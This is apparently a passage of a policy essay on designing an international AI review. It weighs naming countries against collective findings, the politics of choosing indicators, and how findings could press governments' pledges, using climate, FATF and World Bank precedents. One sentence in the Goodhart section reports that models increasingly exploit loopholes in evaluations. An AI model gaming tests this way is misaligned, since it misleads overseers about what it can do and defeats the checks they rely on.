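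Security treaties go further. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports to its governing board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. This happened to Iran after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002. States accepted such inspections as part of binding weapons agreements, so an AI review without an agreement behind it could hardly start with them.

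### The arguments for and against naming countries

Supporters of collective findings argue that governments will take part only if the review can't embarrass them. Nearly every state has attended the human rights review despite being named, which is evidence against this. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but came back that October, and the United States stayed away from its scheduled review in November 2025. The argument about participation is stronger for AI than this attendance record suggests, because a human rights review missing one country still covers 192 others, while an AI review without American cooperation would lose access to most of the frontier developers.

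Governments may also report more candidly if nobody will use their figures against them, but they have other reasons to withhold information. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. A promise not to name countries wouldn't have removed that concern. Dishonesty is also harder to detect if outsiders see only the collective total. In the health evaluations, poorer countries have a reason to admit weaknesses, because donors can use the reports to decide what to fund. Countries with frontier developers would have no such incentive.

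The third argument, that collective findings keep politics out, is hard to reconcile with the Berlin meeting. Nobody there had proposed to grade a country, so governments fought over the categories instead. Collective findings probably reduce political conflict, because a delegate has less to defend, but they don't end it.

The main argument against global findings is that they don't identify which countries are responsible. Suppose developers launch 20 frontier models in a year, 11 of them without a government test beforehand. If ten of those 11 came from one country, its government could deplore the global figure without promising to do anything about it. Voters and journalists there would have no official finding about their own country to hold against the government.

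Defenders can reply that a stocktake doesn't have to assess individual countries, because a separate review can do that, as under the Paris Agreement, and outsiders can break the total down to rank countries. That reply works for climate because countries' emissions figures are public. It would fail for AI if governments and companies supplied their figures on condition that only the total was published. So the stocktake loses fairly little by leaving countries out of its conclusions, provided that the published data still include each country's figures.

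Naming countries also has drawbacks. A bad score can make a government defensive, and reviewers may soften a verdict to keep a powerful country participating. Some lists do seem to change behaviour, such as the international blacklist for financial crime, but banks act on that list, and no AI list has similar backing.

### When a world total identifies its subjects

Collective findings protect countries only if there are enough of them to hide among. Take this invented sentence:

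"Countries that host 80 per cent of the world's measured AI supercomputer capacity supplied incident data this year."

The sentence names no country and sounds like moderately good news, but readers can work out from it that the United States supplied data and China did not. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of that capacity and China about 15 per cent, so the figure could not exceed 25 per cent without the United States and would be at least 90 per cent with both.

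Every other possible value gives both countries away as well.

| Share of capacity in countries that supplied data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | No | No |
| 15–25% | No | Yes |
| 75–85% | Yes | No |
| 90–100% | Yes | Yes |

Values between these bands can't occur with these shares. Because the shares are uncertain, the edges of the bands are too, so a reader could sometimes be wrong about China. The answer for the United States would be clear under any plausible estimate.

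A count such as "Forty of 60 countries supplied incident data" would reveal nothing about either of the two most important countries, but it would give a country with no data centres the same weight as the United States. The reviewers would have to choose between protecting those two countries and showing how much of the world's capacity the data cover.

The same problem arises with companies. When a handful of developers build nearly all frontier models, people will work out within a day who is meant by "one leading developer stopped outside testing", and the developers who didn't stop have every reason to help them.

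Germany's sentence about ten countries was much vaguer than any of these, and governments still rejected it. If an AI review had to negotiate its wording, the American and Chinese governments would have good reason to treat collective findings as findings about themselves. A collective rule would protect them less than it protects most countries, and it would be dishonest to present it to them as anonymity. It would still spare them an official verdict, which has some diplomatic value.

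### Designs between the two

The simplest compromise is to publish national figures without assessing them. The UN's scientific panel already reports how many notable AI models come from American and Chinese institutions, without judging whether either number is too high or too low. This approach suits figures that independent trackers publish anyway, such as each country's share of compute. Governments may still object to the choice of figures, as they did in Berlin, but the panel doesn't need their approval for its text.

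Groups of countries work better where many countries matter. A review could compare countries that host a frontier developer, countries that have only a testing institute, and countries with neither. It should fix each country's group at the start of the period, or show the results under both the old and the new membership, so that a country changing groups doesn't look like a trend. It should also avoid weighting countries by compute within a group. If the United States, with 75 per cent of measured capacity, shared a group with countries that held another 5 per cent, it would have 94 per cent (75/80) of the weight in the group's average.

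The reviewers could also publish anonymised ranges. Suppose ten institutes report how long they had with new models before launch, and the answers range from two to 30 working days. Anyone in the field could guess which institute had 30. The reviewers could instead publish the range for the middle half, say four to nine days. This identifies nobody, but it omits the worst case, which is often the one that most needs attention. If only two institutes contribute, each can work out the other's figure from the range.

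For two rivals, a confidential exchange makes more sense. Under the START nuclear treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged data and inspected each other's sites. The commission that handled disputes under the first treaty met in confidence, according to Wasil and colleagues. The American and Chinese governments could exchange AI incident data on similar terms and tell the review only that they had done so. The arrangement would continue only if both governments wanted it to. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the latest treaty six months later.

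Voluntary country annexes would let governments publish a page about themselves on a common template, ideally after a visit like those health evaluators make. The countries that volunteer will tend to be those with good results to report, so the review should print the number of countries without an annex beside any total. Even a flattering annex gives journalists and opposition parties a public statement to check.

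Reporting findings about companies may be the most useful of these designs, because companies made most of the existing AI promises, control most of the evidence, and have no vote in the UN. Outside scorecards already name them, so an official review would add better data to an established practice. A government might still defend a national champion, and many people will hear a finding about DeepSeek or OpenAI as a finding about China or the United States. But reviewers could describe a failed safeguard without deciding which government should have prevented the failure.

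But company findings can't replace findings about governments. Governments decide whether a country has an incident-reporting law and whether its safety institute can afford enough testers. A review that named only companies would leave out what governments could pledge to change, so it would also need at least the country counts and voluntary annexes.

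## Disputes over which indicators are tracked

Governments and companies would worry less about being named if they could choose what the review measured. Suppose scammers in Kenya start phoning people with cloned voices. If reviewers measure how often voice models refuse to imitate a real person, a bad result suggests that developers should act. If they count police officers trained in digital fraud, a low count suggests that the Kenyan government should act, or donors who could pay for the training. If they survey how many people can recognise a cloned voice, a low number suggests a need for public education. All three are reasonable indicators of the same problem, but each implies that a different group should fix it and pay for it.

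### How a measure assigns blame and money

For *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed the officials and experts who designed international measures of violence against women, human trafficking and human rights.

Of Merry's cases, trafficking is the most useful for AI. Every year the US State Department sorts countries into tiers by how well they fight trafficking, and a government in the lowest tier can lose some American aid. The rankings depend heavily on prosecutions and convictions, so a government that wants a better tier has more reason to convict traffickers than to change its labour laws. Merry argued that this focus on prosecutions and convictions makes trafficking look like a problem for police and courts, and draws attention away from the poverty and migration rules that leave people exposed to it.

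Merry also noticed that new indicators tend to resemble old ones. The people with experience of measuring something usually design the next measure, which she called expertise inertia, and they prefer data that somebody already collects, which she called data inertia. Both would shape an AI review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that compute, testing expertise and data are concentrated in the places that build AI. Reviewers who took the best-documented measures would unintentionally end up with many software tests and very little on how models perform in Amharic.

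Jackson and colleagues found that leaving the choice to technicians doesn't work for AI risk models, because who builds and checks a model, and how much they disclose, can't be cleanly separated from how the model works.

### What each government would put first

The US government objects to international oversight of AI as such. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He called adoption the critical bottleneck and argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. About a week earlier, the United States had forced a recorded vote on the members of the UN AI panel, which it called a "significant overreach". The United States lost 117 to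 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Washington's position hasn't softened much since. In September, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping. That autumn, France asked the G7 countries to set up a group to test advanced models and share incident data. The United States wouldn't join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*. A White House official cited unnecessary bureaucracy.

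The American government wants to measure frontier models, and mostly objects to others doing it. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary scheme that gives federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. According to Brookings, the US also signed the Delhi Declaration at the India summit, alongside China and the EU, so it will sign a joint text if the text is mild enough.

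China asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to ensure that its methods and findings reflect countries at different stages of development. Fudan University's commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), gives an idea of what that could include. It calls for public computing power and public data for poorer countries, as well as independent testing and a unified channel for reporting incidents. The university doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but the commentary suggests that Chinese experts would accept safety measures on the same list as capacity-building.

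Developing countries mostly negotiate through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 countries. Its representative at the February vote asked for rules that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked the two in his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report by tying safety to inclusion and to fair access to compute and data.

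The EU and the UK say less about subjects and more about procedure. At the February vote, the EU's representative stressed scientific independence, and the UK's representative urged the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Their spending and legislation show their preference for frontier risk more clearly. The UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks.

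In this table, only the priorities come from what governments have said or done. The indicators and the last column are inferences.

| | Would put first | A likely headline indicator | Who a bad result would embarrass |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Adoption | Share of firms and public services using AI | Governments with heavy regulation |
| China | Capacity-building | Developing countries with their own trained staff and usable compute | Countries that restrict exports of chips or models |
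| EU and UK | Risks from the most capable models | Share of frontier releases tested by outsiders | Developers and the countries that host them |
| Developing countries | Access, language and compute | Share of people with a good model in their first language | Companies and countries that hold most of the compute |

Each indicator suits the government that proposes it, though that doesn't make any of them wrong. The United States has the most companies with AI to sell. China's developers release many free models, so China would look generous on a measure that counted them.

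Two governments can want the same indicator tracked for opposite reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If a country went from 10 to 30 per cent in two years, almost entirely through American chatbots that work best in English, Kratsios would call that a success. A delegate who worries about dependence could see the same rise as bad news, and would also want a second figure, such as the share of that use that runs on systems the country can inspect.

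### The fights over the two existing reports

Governments have already fought over the scope of the UN panel, and the drafts of its founding resolution show how military AI came to be excluded. The second revision, in June 2025, only mentioned that the UN's earlier digital agreement concerned "the non-military domain". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the next draft, three weeks later, explicitly confined the resolution to non-military AI. In July the negotiators extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the UN General Assembly kept that wording in the final text.

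Under the June wording, the panel could perhaps have argued that experts could still cite evidence about military AI, even though the resolution didn't deal with it. The last change rules out that argument. The panel has concluded that even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its remit where it concerns the military.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks, warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* that the limit to non-military AI could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. If a border police drone and an army drone used the same software and both misidentified a fishing boat, a UN incident count could include only the police drone's error. The General Assembly discusses military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, but a reader would have to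 combine the civilian and military information.

The negotiators also argued about money and control. In March 2025 the G77 (2025) praised the opening paper as a good foundation, but by June it said it couldn't support the draft. It asked for arrangements that put help for developing countries first and gave member states the leading role.

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" for the 2026 edition, dropping subjects such as copyright and the environment. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation. He reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel could cover the rest. The cut is smaller than it sounds because the edition still includes scams, deepfakes and jobs.

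The division of labour depends on the panel covering the topics the Safety Report dropped, and so far it has done so unevenly. The panel covers human rights. It found no standard way to measure AI's full environmental footprint and plans a separate brief on the subject. Coverage of copyright is weaker, since Fudan's commentary lists it among the subjects the panel has barely explored. A stocktake that drew its indicators from these two reports could omit copyright even though no one had decided it was unimportant.

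The United States is not among the countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, although its Department of Commerce was named on the 2025 one. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The department didn't respond when a journalist asked why, and no official reason is on record. Kratsios's speech later that month comes closest to an explanation, but he didn't mention the Safety Report.

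### Doing Business and the adaptation indicators

Two older sets of indicators ran into problems, one because governments cared too much about their scores and the other because governments negotiated the list themselves.

From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments took the ranking seriously, and India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But the Bank's staff measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in any other Indian city did not improve the country's rank. The Bank also gave countries higher scores for looser hiring rules, until trade unions objected and it removed that measure from the ranking.

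In August 2020 the Bank suspended the reports because of irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition, which kept China at 78th when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. The firm attributed the change to pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Georgieva denied acting improperly. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

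A change of seven places would be easy to miss in any ranking. The World Bank was especially exposed to pressure because it needed money from countries it was scoring. An AI review could easily end up in the same position. The UN panel's donors include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Nobody has suggested that these donors influenced the findings. A review should publish its raw data and calculations along with the results, so that outsiders can catch a late change to one country's figures. It should also avoid a single overall rank. The Bank's replacement report, *Business Ready*, gives separate scores.

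The climate adaptation indicators are a milder cautionary example. In 2023 governments agreed on targets for adapting to climate change but not on how to measure them, and gave themselves two years to choose indicators. A group of 78 experts cut thousands of suggestions down to 100. At the Belém climate conference in November 2025, governments adopted 59, many of them reworded in the final days.

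Much of the argument was about money. Developing countries wanted indicators that would show how much finance rich countries had provided. African negotiators were wary of indicators that tracked national budgets, because these could make a poor country's lack of funds look like a lack of effort. After the late rewording, several governments, including Sierra Leone, criticised the indicators in the closing session as hard or impossible to measure. Negotiators agreed to keep refining them for two more years.

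The experts had made a usable list, and the governments had good reasons to care about who would pay. Editing technical definitions quickly and one at a time in a meeting of diplomats caused the damage.

### When people start gaming the measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a good measure stops being good when it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it normally changes along with the thing people care about. When people are under pressure to improve the number, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may leave what it measures unchanged.

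Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

Trying many variants raises the top score even if none is better than the rest. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing only that score would mislead readers, even if it were reported accurately.

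Governments can game indicators more easily than companies can. If a review counts countries with an AI safety institute, a government can qualify by renaming an existing office. A model can also game a test without its developer intending it, since models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

One proposal is to rotate the measures so that nobody can prepare for them. This conflicts with the main purpose of an indicator, which is to provide a constant measure. A stocktake can avoid the conflict by keeping the same question and changing the tasks, while repeating a few old tasks to link the new results to earlier ones, as in a capability series.

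Random audits also help. If each submitted figure has a one in five chance of being checked, a developer that falsifies one figure a year has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of going undetected for three years. If it falsifies three a year, the chance falls to 13 per cent (0.8⁹). This assumes that auditors recognise every false figure they check, which is optimistic. Audits also don't prevent developers from selecting true figures that make them look good.

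The most useful protection is probably to assess each question with several indicators that are hard to improve together. For example, a developer can give outside testers more days by handing over an unfinished model early. Reviewers can detect this if they also record how many serious problems the testers found and whether the tested version was the one released. Two or three indicators per question seem enough, since a longer list gives everyone more favourable numbers to quote.

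### Who should choose

If experts alone choose the indicators, as the Safety Report's writers choose their evidence, they can include a measure that embarrasses a powerful country and replace a test within weeks once models reach the top score. But the field is small, and many of its experts depend on developers for jobs or access. The UN panel's members include the founder of Alibaba Cloud and a Google DeepMind executive. Even honest experts will tend to choose what they already know how to measure. This rule is also weak on legitimacy, because a government that cares most about language and access can fairly ask who decided to put software tests first.

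If states choose the indicators, they can hardly complain that the list was imposed on them. But capture is then almost unavoidable, because the governments under review decide what the review examines. Requiring consensus makes this worse. If experts propose 100 indicators and each of four blocs independently objects to 30 per cent of them, only about 24 would be acceptable to all four (100 × 0.7⁴). Because the American government opposes the whole exercise, a consensus rule might leave none.

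The third option is for states to set the questions and for experts to choose the indicators that answer them, much as the UN panel now chooses evidence within its mandate. Each bloc could get a question it cares about, so the list might cover capability, harm, safeguards, institutions, and access to compute and languages. This is fairer than asking one group of experts to weigh cyberattacks against the lack of a decent model in Swahili, because expertise can't settle that comparison.

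This arrangement moves capture to the stage where governments write the mandate and pick the panel's members. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sent comments on the first draft of the panel's terms, and academics at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) sent recommendations. Both were entitled to do so, but companies generally have the resources to follow a negotiation for longer than civil society groups can. An early draft would have had a 20-member committee appoint the panel, with half the committee nominated by states and half chosen by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Negotiators dropped the committee in favour of a process closer to governments.

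The General Assembly's vote on the panel's members offers one good idea, which was to vote on all 40 names together. Ukraine had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank, but it could only abstain on the whole list. Its complaint about a conflict of interest deserved a proper answer. But if every government could have struck out names, few experts from any controversial country would have remained on the list.

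Governments should vote on the list of indicators as a whole before anyone has results, with a majority either accepting it or sending it back. They shouldn't be able to delete individual indicators or reword definitions at the last minute. The experts should publish the indicators they rejected, with reasons, and stay free to replace a test that is no longer useful with another that measures the same thing.

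This rule balances legitimacy and protection against capture better than the other two, but it can't stop governments from leaving out a question, as they did with military AI. The experts can at least tell readers what the mandate excludes, as the UN panel did in its preliminary report.

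## How aggregate findings could press on national pledges

However well experts choose the indicators, governments still have to act on the results. A finding about the whole world can change one government's behaviour only if several things happen in turn. Experts must publish the finding, and somebody must tie it to that government. An audience that matters to the government, such as its voters, lenders or allies, must start to care. The government must then change its pledge and carry it out.

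The chain can break at any link. If each of the four links after publication held half the time, one finding in 16 would change anyone's conduct. Not every link is always necessary, since a minister sometimes reads a report and acts on it before any journalist has noticed. The links are still worth separating because most studies of international reviews test only one or two of them.

No country has made an AI pledge under a treaty, so all the evidence comes from other fields.

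### Nine pledges in ten mention the climate stocktake

Climate negotiators made each government responsible for linking the stocktake's collective findings to its own pledge. Under Article 4.9 of the Paris Agreement, the results of the stocktake must inform every new pledge, and each government has to specify how. The International Court of Justice has since confirmed in an advisory opinion that the results must inform the pledges, according to IISD's *What NDCs 3.0 Are (and Aren't) Saying About Fossil Fuel Production*.

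On paper, most governments comply by stating that the stocktake informed their pledges. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers the first 64 governments to submit a new pledge. Of these, 88 per cent indicated that the stocktake had informed it and 80 per cent explained how. By the end of August 2026, 154 governments had submitted pledges and 90 per cent of them credited the stocktake, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). If governments that submitted nothing are included, the share falls to about 71 per cent of the 194 countries still in the agreement.

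The explanations are selective. Of the 143 governments that had submitted by June 2026, 76 per cent linked the stocktake to their plans for cutting emissions but only 29 per cent linked it to adaptation, according to UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026).

In *GST in NDCs*, Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) examined 75 pledges that cover about 81 per cent of global emissions. They used a language model to find references to 14 paragraphs on cutting emissions in the stocktake decision, then checked its output by hand. Although 69 pledges mentioned the stocktake, only 53 drew on any of the 14 paragraphs. Pledges most often cited the call to triple renewable capacity and double efficiency gains, which appeared in 45 of them. Only 14 cited the call to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies.

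### Citation and influence

A government can credit the stocktake for a plan it already had, or follow the stocktake without mentioning it. Beuermann and colleagues therefore also counted the pledges that covered each subject, whether or not they cited the stocktake.

| What the stocktake decision called for | Pledges that cover the subject (of 75) | Pledges that credit the stocktake |
|---|---|---|
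| Protecting forests and other ecosystems | 72 | 31 |
| Targets for the whole economy | 66 | 31 |
| A circular economy | 61 | 16 |
| Revisiting existing 2030 targets | 13 | 7 |

The first three rows are hard to interpret, because many governments would have written about forests anyway. The last row, the request to tighten existing targets, is a better test, since few governments would do this without being prompted. Seven pledges cite that request. By September 2025, only 13 countries had updated their 2030 targets, and together they produce less than 1 per cent of global emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). Beuermann and colleagues found that some governments had strengthened their 2030 targets without saying so in the new pledge, so the citation count isn't quite reliable even for this row.

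Reviewers could learn more by comparing each pledge with the previous one. Suppose 35 of the 45 governments that cite the renewables call already had the same target in their previous pledge. At most ten could then have raised their target because of the stocktake, and reviewers would still need dated drafts or officials' accounts to show that any of them did.

Pérez Català, Brandemann and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from GST1 and latest NDCs*, came closer to measuring the stocktake's influence. They read the pledges of seven large developing countries and asked experts in ten countries what had happened to policy at home. They describe the pledges as "superficial alignment" and "cherry-picking". South Africa's government, for example, stated that it had taken all the paragraphs on cutting emissions into account, but later mentioned only the one on renewables. Nigeria's government matched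 its measures to the stocktake's calls in a table. Experts in a few countries did say the stocktake had helped domestic policy, though it helped more with adding clean technology than with giving up fossil fuels. This is the best evidence of influence so far, but it relies on the experts' impressions.

Even counting citations consistently is difficult. Two studies that Victoria Brandemann worked on conflict on Brazil. Beuermann and colleagues report that Brazil left out the section explaining how the stocktake informed its pledge, while Pérez Català and colleagues call that section extensive.

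### What happened to projected emissions

In October 2025 the UN climate secretariat estimated that national pledges would cut emissions by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2035. It raised this to about 12 per cent the following month, when it had 86 pledges, according to IISD (2025). A year later the estimate was 6 per cent. Channel NewsAsia's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) attributes the fall from 10 to 6 per cent to the American withdrawal and to real pledges replacing ones the secretariat had modelled. So the fall doesn't show that the stocktake made any government less ambitious. But the share of governments crediting the stocktake stayed near 90 per cent throughout, so it doesn't indicate how much they will cut.

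Pledges made after the stocktake were also no stronger than those made before it. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) estimates that the revised pledges of 2021 implied a fall in energy-related emissions of about 1 per cent a year until 2030. The new ones imply a rise of 0.4 per cent a year until 2035, or a fall of 0.3 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. The new figure excludes the abandoned American pledge, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the stocktake, but there is still no sign of the acceleration that the stocktake was meant to produce.

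PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026) found that only five pledges were consistent with any of the methods it tested for dividing the cuts needed for 1.5 °C among countries. Global emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but Mail & Guardian reports that the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions are falling.

The record since 2015 is better. C2ES credits the Paris Agreement with helping to lower the warming expected by 2100 from between 3.7 and 4.8 °C in 2015 to between 2.6 and 2.8 °C in 2025. Repeated pledging probably explains some of that drop, but solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over the decade. Only the last two years came after the stocktake, and no one can observe what governments would have pledged in those years without it.

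### What experiments add

Barrett and Dannenberg could make that kind of comparison in a laboratory. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), groups of volunteers played a game for real money. Each player could keep money or pay it into a common fund that benefited the whole group, so everyone was tempted to let the others pay. The groups set a collective target, members pledged individual amounts, and then they decided what to contribute. Players reviewed one another in some groups but not in others.

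In a laboratory experiment, groups with a review set higher targets and their members pledged more, but they did not contribute significantly more. Governments might behave better or worse than the volunteers, who had no voters or ministries to answer to. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an AI review by the pledges that follow it.

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Tingley and Tomz report survey experiments with national samples of Americans. Randomly chosen respondents learned that foreign countries had criticised a failure to comply with the Paris Agreement, and this increased support for complying. The criticism had more effect when the target country had partly complied than when it had done nothing, and the target could weaken the effect by responding. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans.

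These experiments measured opinions, which may not affect how people vote. The respondents also heard criticism of a particular country. A collective finding such as "The world is behind on testing AI models" gives voters no one in particular to blame, so its effect is probably smaller.

### Lists that name countries

Ratings of named countries have a better record. Kelley and Simmons's *Politics by Number* (2015) found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once they appeared in the US State Department's annual trafficking reports, and that countries on the "watch list" were also more likely to do so. The study measured new laws, which don't show that fewer people were trafficked. Because a poor rating could also threaten a country's American aid, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from embarrassment.

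The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has a more powerful list. Its assessors examine countries' laws and practices, and it publicly names those with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" agree to a plan to fix specific problems and leave the list once they have fixed them. Those on its "black list" face calls for countermeasures.

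FATF can't fine anyone, but banks may respond to its lists by imposing extra checks on customers in listed countries, charging them more or no longer dealing with them. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that listing made countries more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing, and that market pressure helps to explain why. Kida and Paetzold, in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joins the grey list.

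A government on that list knows that the finding is about it, what it must fix, and what delay will cost. A collective AI finding such as "45 per cent of frontier use lacks outside testing" provides none of this. By asking every government a specific question, reviewers could make clear that the finding applies to it and what it must fix. The cost of delay is harder to reproduce, because banks can charge a listed country higher interest, but a collective finding doesn't single out any country.

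Customers could take the banks' role. Hospitals and ministries could refuse to buy untested models, and insurers could charge more to cover them. These penalties would fall on developers, who can arrange a test much faster than a parliament can pass a law. But buyers would need to know which models hadn't been tested, and they couldn't learn that from a world total.

Market pressure is also weakest against the countries that dominate the market. The grey list has included Turkey and South Africa but never the United States. Banks can avoid a medium-sized economy more easily than they can avoid the dollar, and many AI customers would find it just as hard to avoid American models.

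### One AI finding and three governments

In the invented example of five developers, outside testing covered 55 per cent of frontier use in year 2, because the largest developer had stopped testing. Suppose that governments had also agreed to make national AI pledges. The review could then attach a question to the finding that every government must answer in its next pledge:

"What will your government do in the next two years to ensure that frontier models developed or widely used in your country are tested by outsiders before release, and how can others check?"

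The words "or widely used" matter, because without them most governments could answer "not applicable".

A government that hosts frontier firms could close the whole gap by requiring tests if the developer that stopped testing is based there. It also has the strongest motive to avoid the question. Its easiest answer is to describe an arrangement it already has. The American government, for instance, could point to its voluntary scheme that gives federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. That answer would be true but wouldn't show how many models went through the scheme. A good follow-up question would be what share of last year's frontier releases the agencies tested. The government might give the number, say it is classified or decline to answer. Given Washington's current hostility to global AI governance, it would more likely submit no pledge at all, and the review could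 only record that none was submitted.

A country with an institute that tests AI models, such as Japan or the UK, can promise testers, money and published results. It can't promise that developers will hand over their models unless a law compels them to cooperate. A useful pledge would commit the institute to testing six frontier releases each year before they launch, and state whether this depends on developers' consent. Pledging to "continue to test advanced models" would be too vague. The pledges also need to name the models, or at least include a way to divide the work. Otherwise, three institutes could each promise six tests and choose the same models, so 18 tests would cover only six releases.

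A country with neither, such as Senegal, could pledge more than general support for international efforts. It could commit its ministries to buying only models with published outside tests. It could also ask another country's institute to test popular models in Wolof, though this would probably depend on outside funding. A developer won't change its plans for one small customer, but it might if 30 governments adopted the same purchasing rule.

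The governments most willing to respond to the findings would probably have the least power over the result. Their responses could still matter if they led to purchases of tested models, because a developer that had stopped testing would then have a commercial reason to resume, even if its own government did nothing.

### Four ways to get better answers

A respond-or-explain duty requires each government either to act on a finding or to explain publicly why it won't. The Paris duty is a weak version, because the rules don't specify which results a government must address. Beuermann and colleagues examined 75 pledges and found that 12 left out even the mandatory information template. They propose a stricter rule, under which governments would first agree on a test of relevance, such as the share of coal in a country's electricity. A country that met the test but ignored the call to reduce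 coal power would have to justify the omission.

The call for outside testing of AI could be relevant to any country that hosts a frontier developer or where more than a tenth of adults use a frontier model every week. A complete answer would include an action, a date and a responsible body. The weakness is that a government can give "national security" as its reason every time. Reviewers could at least print this year's reason next to last year's, so that readers would notice if it had been repeated.

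Sectoral calls are requests for a specific change in one area, such as tripling renewable capacity. Beuermann and colleagues found that calls with clear numbers had much higher uptake, and recommend making more such calls. The numbers may not fully explain the higher uptake, since renewables are also cheap and popular. The seven pledges didn't support Pérez Català and colleagues' expectation that governments would respond more to calls with stronger verbs.

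Governments are more willing to pledge new activities than to end existing ones. In E3G's *NDC Energy Commitments Tracker*, 72 per cent of pledges have a numerical target for renewables, but almost none has specific language on winding down oil and gas production. *Revealed* (Dunne, 2025) found that only about a third of the latest pledges supported the transition away from fossil fuels, and that several governments planned to produce or use more of them. AI pledges would probably follow the same pattern, with many new institutes and very few promises to block the release of an untested model. A call for testing should therefore cover both how many models a country will test and what happens to a model that fails.

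Findings need to reach governments before they write their pledges. Governments had agreed to submit their climate pledges nine to 12 months before the annual conference, so that the secretariat could add them up beforehand. The deadline fell in February 2025, 14 months after the stocktake, and Carbon Brief reports that 95 per cent of countries missed it. A similar wait between stocktake and pledges would be worse for AI, because the evidence goes out of date much faster.

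An AI review could publish its findings in March, collect draft pledges by September and add them up before governments submit final versions in December. The draft stage would let governments see any shortfall while they could still change their pledges. The UN climate secretariat did something similar in 2015, when it totalled countries' intended pledges before the Paris conference. Nine months is tight for a small ministry, though, so the questions should stay the same each round.

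Finance can persuade governments to pledge more. The UN secretariat's estimate of a 6 per cent cut in emissions rises to 9 per cent if governments also meet their conditional targets. India, for example, aims to have about 60 per cent of its electricity capacity from non-fossil sources by 2035 "with the help of transfer of technology and low-cost international finance". An AI fund could pay for tests in languages that the review found neglected. It should pay only for completed tests, because paying for pledges would reward promises alone. This money would have little effect on rich countries that host frontier firms, whose reasons for avoiding outside tests have little to do with cost.

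If governments would accept only one of these designs, respond-or-explain would be the best choice. It ties a collective finding to individual countries without officially judging any of them, and it costs little. Sectoral calls would make the answers more specific, but without a duty to respond, governments could ignore the calls they disliked.

### If rivals pledge only what they already intended

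A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect the American and Chinese governments to pledge nothing new. Each would fear that testing delays its own developers while the other country's developers carry on. A government that already planned to test six models would pledge to test six and present the pledge as a response to the review. The climate record and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment both support the sceptic's view.

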